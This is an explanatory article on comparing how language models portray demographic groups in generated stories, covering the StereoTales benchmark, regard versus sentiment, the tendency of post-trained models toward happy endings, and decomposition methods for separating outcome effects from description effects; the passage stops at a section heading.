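# Controlling for story outcome and sentiment when comparing how language models portray demographic groups

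## How generated stories are used to compare groups

Researchers study short stories written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for social bias. They ask a model for many stories about people from different groups and compare the characters. If the women consistently keep house and the men consistently run companies, the model has probably picked up a stereotype from its training text. This comparison has a weakness, though, because a character who fails tends to be described differently from one who succeeds.

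In a hypothetical example, a researcher asks a model for two stories about a woman enrolling in a language course, one about a woman of 70 and the other about a woman of 25. In the first, Margaret falls behind, feels foolish in front of the class and gives up before the exam. The model describes her as proud, tired and forgetful. In the second, Maya struggles for a month, passes the exam and takes a job in Lisbon. The model describes her as curious and determined. The difference in adjectives could reflect ageism, but it could also reflect the different outcomes. The same model might use "proud" and "tired" for a 25-year-old who gave up, and "determined" for a 70-year-old who passed. In that case, the adjectives would have little to do with age. Two stories aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

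The age in the prompt is an identity cue, a label or name that indicates which group a character belongs to. The outcome is how things turn out for the character, such as success, failure or something mixed. Sentiment is how positive or negative the wording is, and it can differ from the outcome, as when a story describes a death in warm and grateful language. A stereotype is a widely held belief about a social group. Researchers cannot observe a belief in stories, so they look for associations, which are traits, roles or experiences that appear more often in stories about one group than in stories about others.

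Researchers began using generated stories to compare groups fairly late. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a study of older characters in generated fiction, traces the development of these comparisons from early work on word associations to scores for whole passages of generated text. Question-answering tests developed alongside these methods. A well-known one, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), gives a model a short scene and a multiple-choice question and counts how often it picks the stereotyped answer. Developers still use it, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has a section on it. But strong models now make almost no mistakes on such tests. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, cite a score of 99.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, and they argue that these tests measure whether a model recognises a stereotype,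 not whether it writes one. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, add that stories can expose assumptions that stay hidden in narrower tasks such as reviewing job applications.

Some story tests leave the character's identity open and count which identities the model chooses. The prompts in *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), for example, specify a job and a setting but not who the protagonist is. For *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (2024), Spillner asked GPT-3.5 for stories about a day in the life of people in 66 professions. Women were the protagonists in 1,171 of 1,782 stories, including most of those about doctors, attorneys and astronauts, jobs that people tend to associate with men. Finkley and colleagues found nearly the opposite in stories about talking animals, where 40.6% of 23,800 stories had a masculine character and 2.2% had a feminine one.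 The direction of a bias can evidently depend on the kind of story the researcher asks for.

In other tests, researchers put the identity in the prompt and look at what the model adds. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) requested bedtime stories with prompts that differed only in the word "daughter" or "son". Across 62,873 stories from 16 models, stories for sons emphasized agency (acting, deciding, achieving) more and communion (warmth and ties to others) less than stories for daughters. StereoTales also puts the identity in the prompt, on a much larger scale.

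### A story-based test, step by step

Le Jeune and colleagues, most of them at the AI testing company Giskard, chose 19 attributes, from age and religion to housing and literacy, with 79 possible values in total. They also wrote 36 scenarios, such as playing chess, going to jail, applying for food stamps and buying a luxury vacation home. They paired every value with every scenario to make 2,844 prompts, one of which describes a non-binary person going to a concert. Native speakers translated the materials by hand so that the test could run in ten languages. Each of 23 models wrote one story per prompt in each language, for a total of about 650,000 stories.

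The prompt specifies a story of about 200 words with plenty of detail about the character's background, such as education, political orientation, immigration status and housing, and leaves the rest of the character to the model. Few ordinary users would ask for such detail, so the stories contain more demographic information than everyday requests would produce. This helps the statistical analysis but makes the test a little less natural than the phrase "open-ended generation" suggests.

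Three small language models then read each story and extract all 19 attributes, choosing each value from a fixed list or answering "unknown". The researchers keep the majority answer and record the value as unknown if there is no majority. When they checked 30 English and French stories by hand, the extracted values contradicted the human reader's on 4.8% of entries and were "unknown" on another 8.7% that the human could fill in. Those figures are decent, but 30 stories is a small sample for a collection this size, and the check did not cover the other eight languages.

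The forms then go into contingency tables, which are grids of counts. For gender and profession, the rows are the genders that the prompts imposed, the columns are the professions that the models supplied, and each cell holds the number of stories with that combination. Fisher's exact test first tests whether the columns depend on the rows. If it finds a dependence, and the effect is at least medium-sized, a second round of testing checks each cell for over-representation.

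At the usual 5% threshold, roughly one cell in twenty can appear significant by chance, and the tables for a single model have more than 5,000 cells. Le Jeune and colleagues correct for this at both stages with standard procedures that tighten the threshold as the number of tests grows.

Passing a significance test only shows that a difference is unlikely to be chance. It may still be tiny. For size, the study uses lift, the share of a group's stories that have some feature divided by the share of all stories that have it:

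Lift(a, b) = P(b given a) / P(b)

In an invented example, one model writes 360 stories for each of the three gender values (36 scenarios in ten languages), and some of the characters work in the arts.

| Gender in the prompt | Stories | Characters in the arts | Share | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | 360 | 180 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Woman | 360 | 20 | 5.6% | 0.28 |
| Man | 360 | 16 | 4.4% | 0.22 |
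| All | 1,080 | 216 | 20% | 1 |

Half of the non-binary characters work in the arts, compared with a fifth of all characters, so the lift is 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5. StereoTales keeps a pair of values only if its lift is at least 2, so this pair would qualify.

Lift can understate the difference between groups because its baseline includes the group itself. In the example, non-binary characters are ten times as likely to be artists as the men and women together (50% against 5%), yet the lift is only 2.5, and it could not exceed 3 even if every artist were non-binary. Rare features can inflate lift, because the denominator is so small that a few stories can produce a very high ratio. Le Jeune and colleagues list one lift of 116.7, for children whom a single model wrote as asexual. They dropped the lift threshold when comparing languages, because the mix of characters changes with the language of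 the prompt, and lift changes with it.

### What StereoTales found

With all languages pooled, 784 associations passed. Many are harmless, such as those linking children with being students and retired people with being old. To identify the harmful ones, the researchers asked 247 people in the United Kingdom how far each association reinforces a harmful stereotype, which the instructions explained as a common belief about a group that could contribute to prejudice or unfair treatment. Each association got about eight ratings on a five-point scale, and the 118 (15%) with a median rating of 4 or more counted as harmful.

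Every model produced some harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with roughly 200 harmless ones per model. Anthropic's three models produced between 21 and 38 despite near-perfect BBQ scores, and the paper singles out Claude Opus 4.6 as the exception to the company's generally lower counts. Models that users rank higher on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena had somewhat more harmful associations, with a rank correlation of 0.48 across 21 models. These were leading models in the spring of 2026, and newer ones have since replaced several of them, but nothing in the data suggests that capability alone eliminates the associations.

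Many of the associations appear in models from different companies. All 23 models disproportionately put non-binary characters in the arts (average lift 2.9) and gave manual workers a basic education (4.7). Twelve made characters in business, finance and law disproportionately Jewish, with a lift of 8.8. The paper gives two figures, a fifth and a quarter, for the share of harmful associations that appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues take the overlap as a sign of a common source, probably shared training data and similar alignment methods, though the study did not test this directly.

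On a smaller set of prompts, adding an instruction not to rely on stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations from 94 to 81, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Adding an instruction to write with "fairness and objectivity" left the number at 94.

The participants rated pairings of attributes, such as low income with basic education, without seeing any stories. "Harmful" therefore describes the pairing and doesn't indicate whether a given story portrayed its character with sympathy or contempt. The panel was also 90% white and entirely British, so it may have missed stereotypes that readers elsewhere would recognize. Le Jeune and colleagues regard their counts as lower bounds for that reason.

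The design gives every group the same situations, but the stories can end differently. Muslim characters go to jail in as many prompts as atheist characters do, and buy a vacation home in as many. The model has to write the events "leading up to" the situation, and the prompt doesn't specify an ending, so a character on the way to hospital may recover in one story and die in another. In practice, models strongly tend to write happy endings, which narrows the range. None of the 19 attributes records the outcome. If an attribute changes during the story, the extractors note its value at the beginning, so a man who loses his job in the last paragraph is recorded as employed.

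That rule keeps some effects of the ending out of the results, but not all of them, because a writer heading for a particular ending prepares for it. A story that ends with an eviction needs a tenant, probably one with little money and an insecure job. If a model wrote more evictions for one group than for another, more of that group's characters would have insecure jobs from the first line, and the table would record an association between group and employment without showing that the plot produced it. Nobody can tell from the published counts how often this happens. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty. For example, they suspect that the harmful associations of Christian characters in English really belong to Latin American working-class immigrants, whom the models often make Christian. Their method counts two attributes at a time, so it can't identify which of several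 linked attributes is responsible for an association.

### Sentiment and regard

StereoTales counts facts about characters. Other studies score the language, most often with a sentiment analyser, a program that rates how positive or negative a text is. These scores can be the wrong measure for comparing groups, because a sentence can make someone look bad in neutral words. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) showed this with sentences that GPT-2 and another early language model generated from openings such as "The woman worked as" or "The man was known for". Two popular analysers rated a sentence about someone who "worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, although people think badly of pimps.

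Sheng and colleagues introduced a measure separate from sentiment, called regard. It measures how a text presents a person's social standing, meaning whether a reader would think better or worse of the person or the group they represent. Their examples, which use XYZ in place of the group, show that sentiment and regard can differ. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is sad but respectful, while "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has cheerful wording but demeans its subject.

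How often sentiment and regard diverge depends on the topic. Annotators labelled 360 sentences for both without knowing which group each sentence was about. After unclear cases were removed, the correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.95 for sentences about a person's reputation but 0.70 for sentences about jobs. For jobs, the automatic sentiment analyser's scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with the human regard labels. When the researchers trained a classifier to score regard directly, it showed wider gaps between groups in negative portrayals than the sentiment scores had. These were single sentences, and a 200-word story leaves far more room for sentiment and regard to diverge. A sentiment score would also miss stereotypes expressed in flattering language.

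Under the annotators' instructions, "Finland won against Russia" counts as positive language and "Russia lost to Finland" as negative, though both describe the same result. Regard depends on the cause of an outcome as well as on the outcome itself. A sentence in which a neighbour murders XYZ has no effect on regard under the guidelines, because the murder does not reflect on the victim. Being laid off is usually due to circumstances, while being fired suggests that the person did something to deserve it. By that reasoning, Margaret, who gave up her language course, might well lose some of the reader's regard. If the college had cancelled the course, she would still have missed the exam but would have kept the reader's regard.

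## Why most generated stories end well

Unless the prompt calls for something else, language models tend to write stories in which characters get through trouble and end up better off, or at least at peace with what happened. Most sets of generated stories therefore contain few failures, so researchers have little material for studying how a model describes people who fail. The evidence for this tendency toward good endings is strong for older models and less direct for current ones, and its cause is still uncertain.

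### Story arcs in films and in GPT-4's plots

The clearest figures come from film plots. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 819 synopses of recent English-language films from Wikipedia, leaving out well-known films that GPT-4 might have memorised. They changed the names in each film's title and opening situation, then gave GPT-4 the altered title and opening along with the genre and asked for a synopsis. Each human plot has a GPT-4 counterpart with the same starting point and roughly the same length, so differences in subject matter can't easily explain differences in their endings.

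Sixteen annotators with a background in English or story analysis then labelled 440 of the synopses, with three people reading each one. They chose from seven arcs, based on a scheme by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, that describe how the protagonist's fortunes rise and fall. In "man in a hole", for example, a character who starts out well gets into trouble and finds a way out. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

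| Arc | Human synopses | GPT-4 synopses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, then fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Gradual rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The two falling arcs account for 23.9% of the human synopses and 3.0% of GPT-4's. The share of unhappy endings may be somewhat higher for both, because the scheme has a third arc that ends low, a rise followed by a sharp fall. "Man in a hole" was the most common arc in the human synopses too, but GPT-4 used it even more often, in more than half of its synopses.

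Tian and colleagues also tracked the protagonist's mood by having GPT-4 supply three adjectives for the character's emotions in each sentence, then looking up how positive those adjectives were in a standard word list. The generated plots were more positive than the films, and the gap widened from the midpoint to the end. The major setback and the climax also came earlier in GPT-4's plots than in the films, and the researchers noticed that GPT-4 often resolved them quickly.

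These findings come from one 2023 model writing one kind of text. The percentages may not apply to a 200-word story by a newer model, but later studies using other measures found results in the same direction.

Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, studied character relations in about 1,000 science-fiction stories by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. They linked two characters whenever both appeared in the same short passage, and scored each link +1 if a sentiment classifier rated the pair's shared passages positive on balance and −1 if it rated them negative. The average link score was between 0.24 and 0.66 for the four models and −0.06 for 168 human stories. About 83% of the links in an average GPT-4o story were positive, compared with 47% in an average human one.

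The human stories came from Project Gutenberg, an archive of mostly older, out-of-copyright books, so part of the gap may reflect changes in taste. The method also measures the sentiment of the passage, not the relationship itself or the outcome of the plot. Two old friends who meet only at a funeral would probably get a negative link.

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, found much the same mood in 11,800 stories by GPT-4o mini, 50 for each of 236 countries. The stories tone down real conflicts and emphasise nostalgia and reconciliation. In the usual plot, someone lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. Elkins (2026) quotes this plot summary in *The AI-Fiction Paradox*.

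### Endings in newer models

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, tested five models from the past year or so, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They derived writing prompts from 10,272 published short stories and had each model write a story for every prompt, at an average of several thousand words. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to answer about 300 multiple-choice questions on the plot, characters and structure of each story, human and generated. On a small sample, its answers agreed well with those of two human readers.

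The protagonist's own choices drove the resolution in 69% of the generated stories and 46% of the human ones. The main conflict ended in inner understanding or acceptance in 47% of the generated stories and 27% of the human ones. Human authors were also more willing to leave endings ambiguous and more often wrote protagonists who made morally mixed choices.

Neither percentage measures whether the character ends up better or worse off. A woman who comes to terms with losing her house has reached inner acceptance, but she has still lost the house. Stories with tidy endings can also be bleak. Of the five models, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the tidiest endings and the bleakest settings, with 88% of its settings tagged as bleak and oppressive. Newer models tend to resolve their stories and to have the protagonist bring about the resolution. This pattern could reflect a strong preference for success,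 but it would also fit a model that writes many stories in which characters accept a loss.

### How post-training changes the emotions in a story

Many researchers suspect post-training, the training after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Outsiders can't easily check this on commercial models, because they seldom have access to the versions from before post-training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes those versions for its OLMo models, and Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, used four successive checkpoints (saved versions) of a single OLMo model with 32 billion parameters:

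- The base model had completed only pretraining.
- The SFT version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.
- The DPO version added direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred kind more likely.
- The RLVR version added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

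Because the four versions share their architecture and pretraining, differences between them should come mostly from the later training.

The researchers used human-written stories: 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 that recruited writers wrote in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences and had every version of the model write the rest five times from each cutoff. They then compared these continuations with the rest of the original story.

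A classifier then assigned each sentence one main emotion. The "conflict" category consists of anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, so it covers hostile feelings but not every kind of plot trouble. The table gives the share of sentences in each category for the *New Yorker* stories, omitting a small remainder.

| Emotion | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
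| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Fear and anxiety | 8.0% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| Warmth | 6.4% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |

Compared with the human authors' stories, the base model's contained more than twice as much conflict, and the final version's contained well under half as much. Post-training also made the stories more uniform. The final version moved from topic to topic in more even steps, and its style varied only about half as much from story to story as the human authors' did.

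The base model's excess of conflict seems limited to the *New Yorker* stories. Its conflict level was close to the human one in the workshop stories (12.2% against 11.2%) and on StoryStar (9.7% against 9.9%). The final version fell to about half the human level in these two collections too, at 5.9% and 5.2%.

More than nine tenths of the fall in the *New Yorker* stories happened between the base model and the SFT version, but the prompt also changed at that point. The base model received only the beginning of the story, while the later versions were also told to continue it to its conclusion. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by giving the base model the same kind of instruction in plain text. The combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 79.0% to 68.9%, compared with 36.5% for the SFT version, so the instruction accounts for about a quarter of the drop from the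 base model to the SFT version. It could account for more of the fall in conflict alone, because surprise rose when the instruction was added. The instruction made little difference in the other two collections.

The classifier is a weaker part of the evidence. It was trained on labels from GPT-5.5 and matched them on 66% of test sentences when the emotions were grouped into four families. But the researchers used the same classifier on the human and the generated text, and their simulation indicates that its errors make the gap look smaller than it is.

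Li and colleagues then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three other models, using conflict and surprise combined. The share was lower in the instruction-tuned version in all nine comparisons (three models, three collections). For *New Yorker* stories, it fell from 67.6% to 38.9% in Qwen2.5-32B, from 68.4% to 35.3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 55.1% to 32.8% in Gemma-3-12B.

Those final figures are close to the human ones, which were between 33% and 41% depending on the subset of stories. OLMo ended at 20.7%, about half the human level. On the other two collections, all three models stayed above the human level even after instruction tuning, and Llama was at more than twice that level. The direction of the change therefore looks general, but only OLMo ended up with far less conflict than human fiction after post-training.

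The study measures emotions throughout a continuation but doesn't classify how the story turns out, so its results don't show how many stories end happily. A character can die, for example, without anyone in the story getting angry. Neutral narration increased after fine-tuning, but sadness did not decline. Sadness finished slightly above the human level and warmth slightly below it. If post-training had simply made the stories happier, one would expect the opposite.

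The 90% cut comes closest to isolating the ending, since the model writes only the last tenth of the story. There, conflict and surprise made up 39.5% of the human sentences and 19.5% of the final version's. The gap is almost the same at the 40% cut, where the model writes more than half of the story (42.0% against 21.1%). Tian and colleagues, by contrast, found that the gap in mood grew towards the end. The results may differ because OLMo was continuing a human author's story, whose opening had already set the tone, while GPT-4 in their study had made up nearly the whole plot. Li and colleagues expect larger effects when models write freely.

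### Possible causes

Pretraining on human text is unlikely to be what removed conflict from generated stories, because the OLMo base model wrote about as much conflict as the human authors, or more, in all three collections. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) also points to later training, along with model size, because it finds that models converge on generic narratives as they grow in size and go through post-training.

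Most of the fall happened during supervised fine-tuning, so the example answers used in that stage are an obvious possible cause. Li and colleagues suggest that such data may contain too much practical, task-oriented prose, whose tone carries over into fiction. They did not examine the data in enough detail to test this.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, did look at the training data, but to study a different pattern, the repetition of stock words. They collected 20,000 stories from four current models using minimal prompts such as "Write a story." Just over half of the stories featured a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 stock words, such as the names Elias and Mara. They also identified 78,958 stories in the post-training data for OLMo 3, which belongs to the model family that Li and colleagues studied. These included plenty of fan fiction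 and some adult material, and only 3.8% contained any of the stock words.

Evidently a model doesn't reproduce its training stories in proportion to how common they are. If that holds for endings too, happy endings need not dominate the training data to become the default. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment training steers models towards the safest stories in their training data, away from adult content and copyrighted characters. A preference for safe material could plausibly favour gentle plots too, but they did not measure endings. Stock words were more frequent in the stories used for preference optimization (8.0%) and reinforcement learning (10.9%) than in those used for fine-tuning (3.0%), whereas conflict had mostly disappeared by the end of fine-tuning, so the stock words and the lack of conflict may well have different origins.

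Another possible explanation is that the people who rate answers during training prefer pleasant, familiar stories, so preference training produces more of them. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) cites earlier evidence of a "typicality bias", a preference for predictable patterns that models learn from human ratings. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) reports a small experiment that paired ten prize-winning human stories with GPT-4o stories on the same premises. Readers recognised the generated stories as kitschy, even when they liked them better. These findings make the explanation plausible, but neither study shows that raters prefer happy endings, and a predictable story can end badly, as most tragedies do.

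Developers usually train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer, and use its scores instead of having people rate every answer. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested existing reward models on pairs of stories in which one was the better choice. The reward models did much worse when the better story was by a human and the other by a language model than when both were generated, which suggests that they favour generated writing. Training with such a reward model would tend to reinforce whatever language models already do, including writing happy endings. This could explain why the skew persists, but not how it began. It also fits the OLMo figures poorly, because conflict had already fallen to 10.6% before preference optimization began and dropped by only another three points afterwards.

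Elkins adds safety training to the list, which may discourage conflict and transgression, and describes all of these explanations as hypotheses. A proper test would train the same model twice, changing only the share of unhappy stories in the examples or among the preferred answers, and compare the endings. Such experiments seem to be rare. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) surveyed the field in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* and found that work on generating stories relies almost entirely on prompting rather than further training.

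Some of the skew may also come from how researchers prompt the models. Many of these studies used short, generic prompts, and preliminary results from Elkins's lab indicate that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on the prompt, the means of access and the workflow.

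## How endings distort a comparison between groups

The mix of happy and unhappy endings can distort a comparison in two ways. If a model gives one group more unhappy endings than another, it will probably describe the two groups differently overall, even if it describes failure the same way for both. If nearly all stories end well for every group, a difference that exists only in the unhappy stories will hardly show. Giving each group the same mix of endings removes the first distortion but doesn't make up for a shortage of unhappy stories.

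### When one group gets more unhappy endings

Suppose a researcher counts how often a model calls its characters "anxious". A group's overall rate depends on how common each outcome is in its stories, and on how often the word appears in stories with that outcome:

P(w given g) = sum over outcomes o of P(o given g) × P(w given o, g)

Here w is the word, g is the group and o is the outcome. The overall rate is a weighted average, with the outcome shares as the weights.

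In an invented example, "anxious" appears in 10% of happy stories and 50% of unhappy ones, whichever group the character belongs to. The groups differ only in what share of their stories end happily.

| Group | Stories that end happily | "Anxious" in happy stories | "Anxious" in unhappy stories | "Anxious" overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| B | 60% | 10% | 50% | 26% |

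For group A, the overall rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%. For group B, it is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%. A researcher who saw only the last column would correctly report that the model calls B's characters anxious nearly twice as often. This happens because the model makes B's characters fail more often, and it calls characters anxious more often when they fail. It has no special tendency to link B with anxiety.

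Demographers have long had the same problem with death rates, since a town can have a high death rate simply because its residents are old. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a way to split a gap between two rates into a part due to the make-up of the groups and a part due to everything else. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the formulas. For stories, the two parts are:

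Composition difference = sum over o of [P(o given B) − P(o given A)] × the average of the two groups' rates of w in stories with outcome o

Within-outcome difference = sum over o of [P(w given o, B) − P(w given o, A)] × the average of the two groups' shares of outcome o

In the example, B has 30 percentage points fewer happy stories, which contributes −0.3 × 10% = −3 points to the gap. It has 30 points more unhappy stories, which contributes 0.3 × 50% = +15 points. The composition difference is therefore 12 points, which is the entire gap, and the within-outcome difference is zero.

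The calculation uses only shares and rates, so a researcher can do it from a published table, without access to the stories, if the table breaks the counts down by outcome. The StereoTales tables do not break them down this way.

The result also depends on how finely the researcher sorts the outcomes. "Unhappy" could cover both a failed exam and a death. If B's unhappy stories contain more deaths, some of the apparent within-outcome difference is a difference in how bad the endings are. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which uses a later version of the method to study ethnic and gender gaps in the United Kingdom, cautions more generally that the part of a gap that measured characteristics don't explain includes the effect of anything the researchers did not measure.

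### When unhappy endings are too rare

In a second invented example, both groups have the same mix of happy and unhappy endings. In happy stories, the model calls 10% of the characters in each group anxious. In unhappy stories, it calls 30% of A's characters anxious and 60% of B's. This is a large difference in how the model describes people who fail, but its effect on the overall rates depends on the share of stories that end unhappily.

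| Share of happy endings in both groups | "Anxious" overall, A | "Anxious" overall, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10.4% | 11.0% | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 20% | 35% | 15 points |

When 98% of stories end happily, a 30-point gap between groups in the unhappy stories shrinks to 0.6 points overall, because those stories make up only 2% of the total. Kitagawa's method doesn't help, because although it correctly attributes all 0.6 points to the difference within outcomes, a researcher who sees such a small number is unlikely to look further.

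A gap that small is also hard to tell from chance. With 1,000 stories per group, the counts would be about 104 and 110. If the model treated the two groups identically, random variation would still produce a gap at least that large in about two out of three comparisons.

Looking only at the unhappy stories makes the gap larger but leaves very little data. Of the 1,000 stories in each group, about 20 end badly, and the word would appear in about 6 of A's and 12 of B's. B's characters are twice as likely to be anxious, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.11, above the usual 5% threshold. The researcher would need 40 to 50 unhappy stories per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means generating 2,000 to 2,500 stories per group if 2% end badly, but only 80 to 100 if half do. A study that tests thousands of words at once would need even more stories to meet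 its stricter threshold.

Each model in StereoTales wrote 360 stories about retired people, for example. If 2% of those ended badly, there would be only about seven unhappy stories, far too few to compare across groups. Finding no difference between groups in such a set would mostly reflect how the model writes about people who succeed.

In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) had a small Llama model write stories about two characters from different groups in everyday places such as a school. The characters nearly always cooperated, supported each other or made up after a quarrel. The researchers suspected that this positive tone was hiding associations, so they also tried a prompt that asked for both positive and negative events and another that asked for difficulties and disappointments. The number of associations for female characters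 rose from 277 with the plain prompt to 423 with the mixed one and 524 with the negative one. For male characters, it rose from 167 to 251 to 329.

We would expect these increases if many differences appear only when things go wrong, but they don't prove it, because a negative prompt can change other things too. It might give one group worse outcomes than the other, which would add composition differences, or make the model use more emotional words, which would give the researchers more to count. The numbers for racial and religious groups also rose less consistently.

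Differences that appear only under certain conditions also occur outside fiction. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, asked 11 models to rate the urgency of emergency calls that differed only in a person's religious appearance, gender or race. Across 19,800 ratings, bias appeared when the incident's seriousness was unclear and largely disappeared when the call made the right priority obvious. In an audit made up mostly of clear-cut calls, the models would have looked close to fair.

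### When unequal endings and unequal descriptions combine

Real stories can have both kinds of difference at once, and how much of the gap each one explains then depends on how the researcher calculates it. Suppose A has 90% happy endings and B has 60%, as in the first example, and "anxious" appears at the rates in the second example: in 10% of happy stories for both groups, 30% of A's unhappy stories, and 60% of B's. The overall rates are 12% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 18 points.

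A researcher could estimate the effect of the endings by keeping A's descriptions and giving A B's endings. A's rate would then rise from 12% to 18%, so the endings would account for 6 points of the gap and the descriptions for the other 12. The researcher could also keep B's descriptions and give B A's endings. B's rate would then fall from 30% to 15%, so the endings would account for 15 points and the descriptions for only 3.

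| Whose rates the calculation uses | Composition difference | Within-outcome difference |
|---|---|---|
| A's | 6 points | 12 points |
| B's | 15 points | 3 points |
| The average of both (Kitagawa) | 10.5 points | 7.5 points |

The endings explain a third of the gap in the first row and five sixths of it in the second, though the stories are the same. The two rows differ by 9 points only because B has more unhappy endings and the model also describes B's failures differently. Kitagawa also proposed a three-part version that lists this interaction separately. Here it would give 6 points for the endings, 3 for the descriptions and 9 for the combination, which seems the most honest way to report such a case.

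Economists use a more general version of the method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which replaces the table of rates with a regression for each group. *Content vs. Form* (2026) applies it to student essays, dividing the score gap between students from richer and poorer families into a part due to content and a part due to writing style. This version also requires choosing which group's rates to use, and the paper measures both parts with a scoring rule estimated from the richer students' essays.

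Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, show that the choice of reference group can change the direction of a result as well as its size. They compared hospital deaths among men and women in intensive care, repeating the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients. With a simple linear regression, switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one of the two parts in 27 subsets. With TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tables, this happened in 76. Only 2 of the 27 reversals and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level, so most could have been noise.

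Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher than women's. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to the men's rate. With men as the reference group, the same differences seemed to lower it by 0.7 points, though this estimate was not distinguishable from zero. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both results. They warn against averaging them because the average hides the fact that they have opposite signs.

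With only two outcomes, the composition difference changes sign only if a word is more common in stories with unhappy endings for one group and in stories with happy endings for the other. For example, a model might call old characters "dignified" mostly when they lose and young characters mostly when they win. More unhappy endings would then make the word more common for the old and less common for the young, so no single number could describe the effect of the endings.

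### Why "confounder" is the wrong word for the ending

A story's outcome can distort a comparison between groups, but it is not strictly a confounder. A confounder is a third factor that influences both what the researcher is comparing and the result. In a medical study, for instance, men may be more likely than women to receive a drug and also more likely to recover. The drug will then look more effective than it is unless the researchers compare men with men and women with women.

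In a story test, the researcher chooses the identity cue before the model writes anything, so nothing in the story can influence the cue. But the cue may change the outcome, which may in turn change the description. The outcome would then be a mediator, a factor on the path from cause to effect.

"Confounder" would be accurate in some other designs. If a researcher used hospital scenarios for one group and holiday scenarios for another, the scenario would affect the descriptions and differ between the groups, but the identity cue would not have caused that difference. Confounding could also occur when the prompt leaves the identity open, because a bleak prompt might make an unhappy ending more likely and also change which group the model assigns to its protagonist.

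A researcher can't tell from the data alone whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) explains that any data a confounder could produce could also come from a mediator. The difference matters because researchers should normally remove a confounder's influence, whereas a mediator's influence is part of the cause's effect.

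*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; originally 2001) illustrates the difference between total and direct effects with a contraceptive pill. The pill may cause blood clots through its chemistry, but it also prevents pregnancy, another cause of clots. A woman deciding whether to take it would want to know its total effect on her risk, while a scientist studying the chemistry would want to know the direct effect, which leaves out the protection from avoiding pregnancy. Either effect could be larger, and they could even have opposite signs.

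Matched prompts measure the total difference, because the researcher changes the cue and lets everything else in the story follow. The total difference describes what users will get. If parents ask for a hundred bedtime stories about daughters and a hundred about sons, it is how the two sets will differ, whatever the reason.

The difference at a fixed outcome shows only whether the model describes a woman who fails differently from a man who fails. Pearl notes that courts ask something similar in discrimination cases, namely whether the employer would have treated an applicant of another race or sex the same way if everything else had been equal. The distinction could determine what a developer needs to fix, since changing how a model describes people who fail won't help if the problem is that it makes one group fail more often. Whether researchers should hold the outcome fixed at all is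 disputed.

### What a difference at a fixed outcome means

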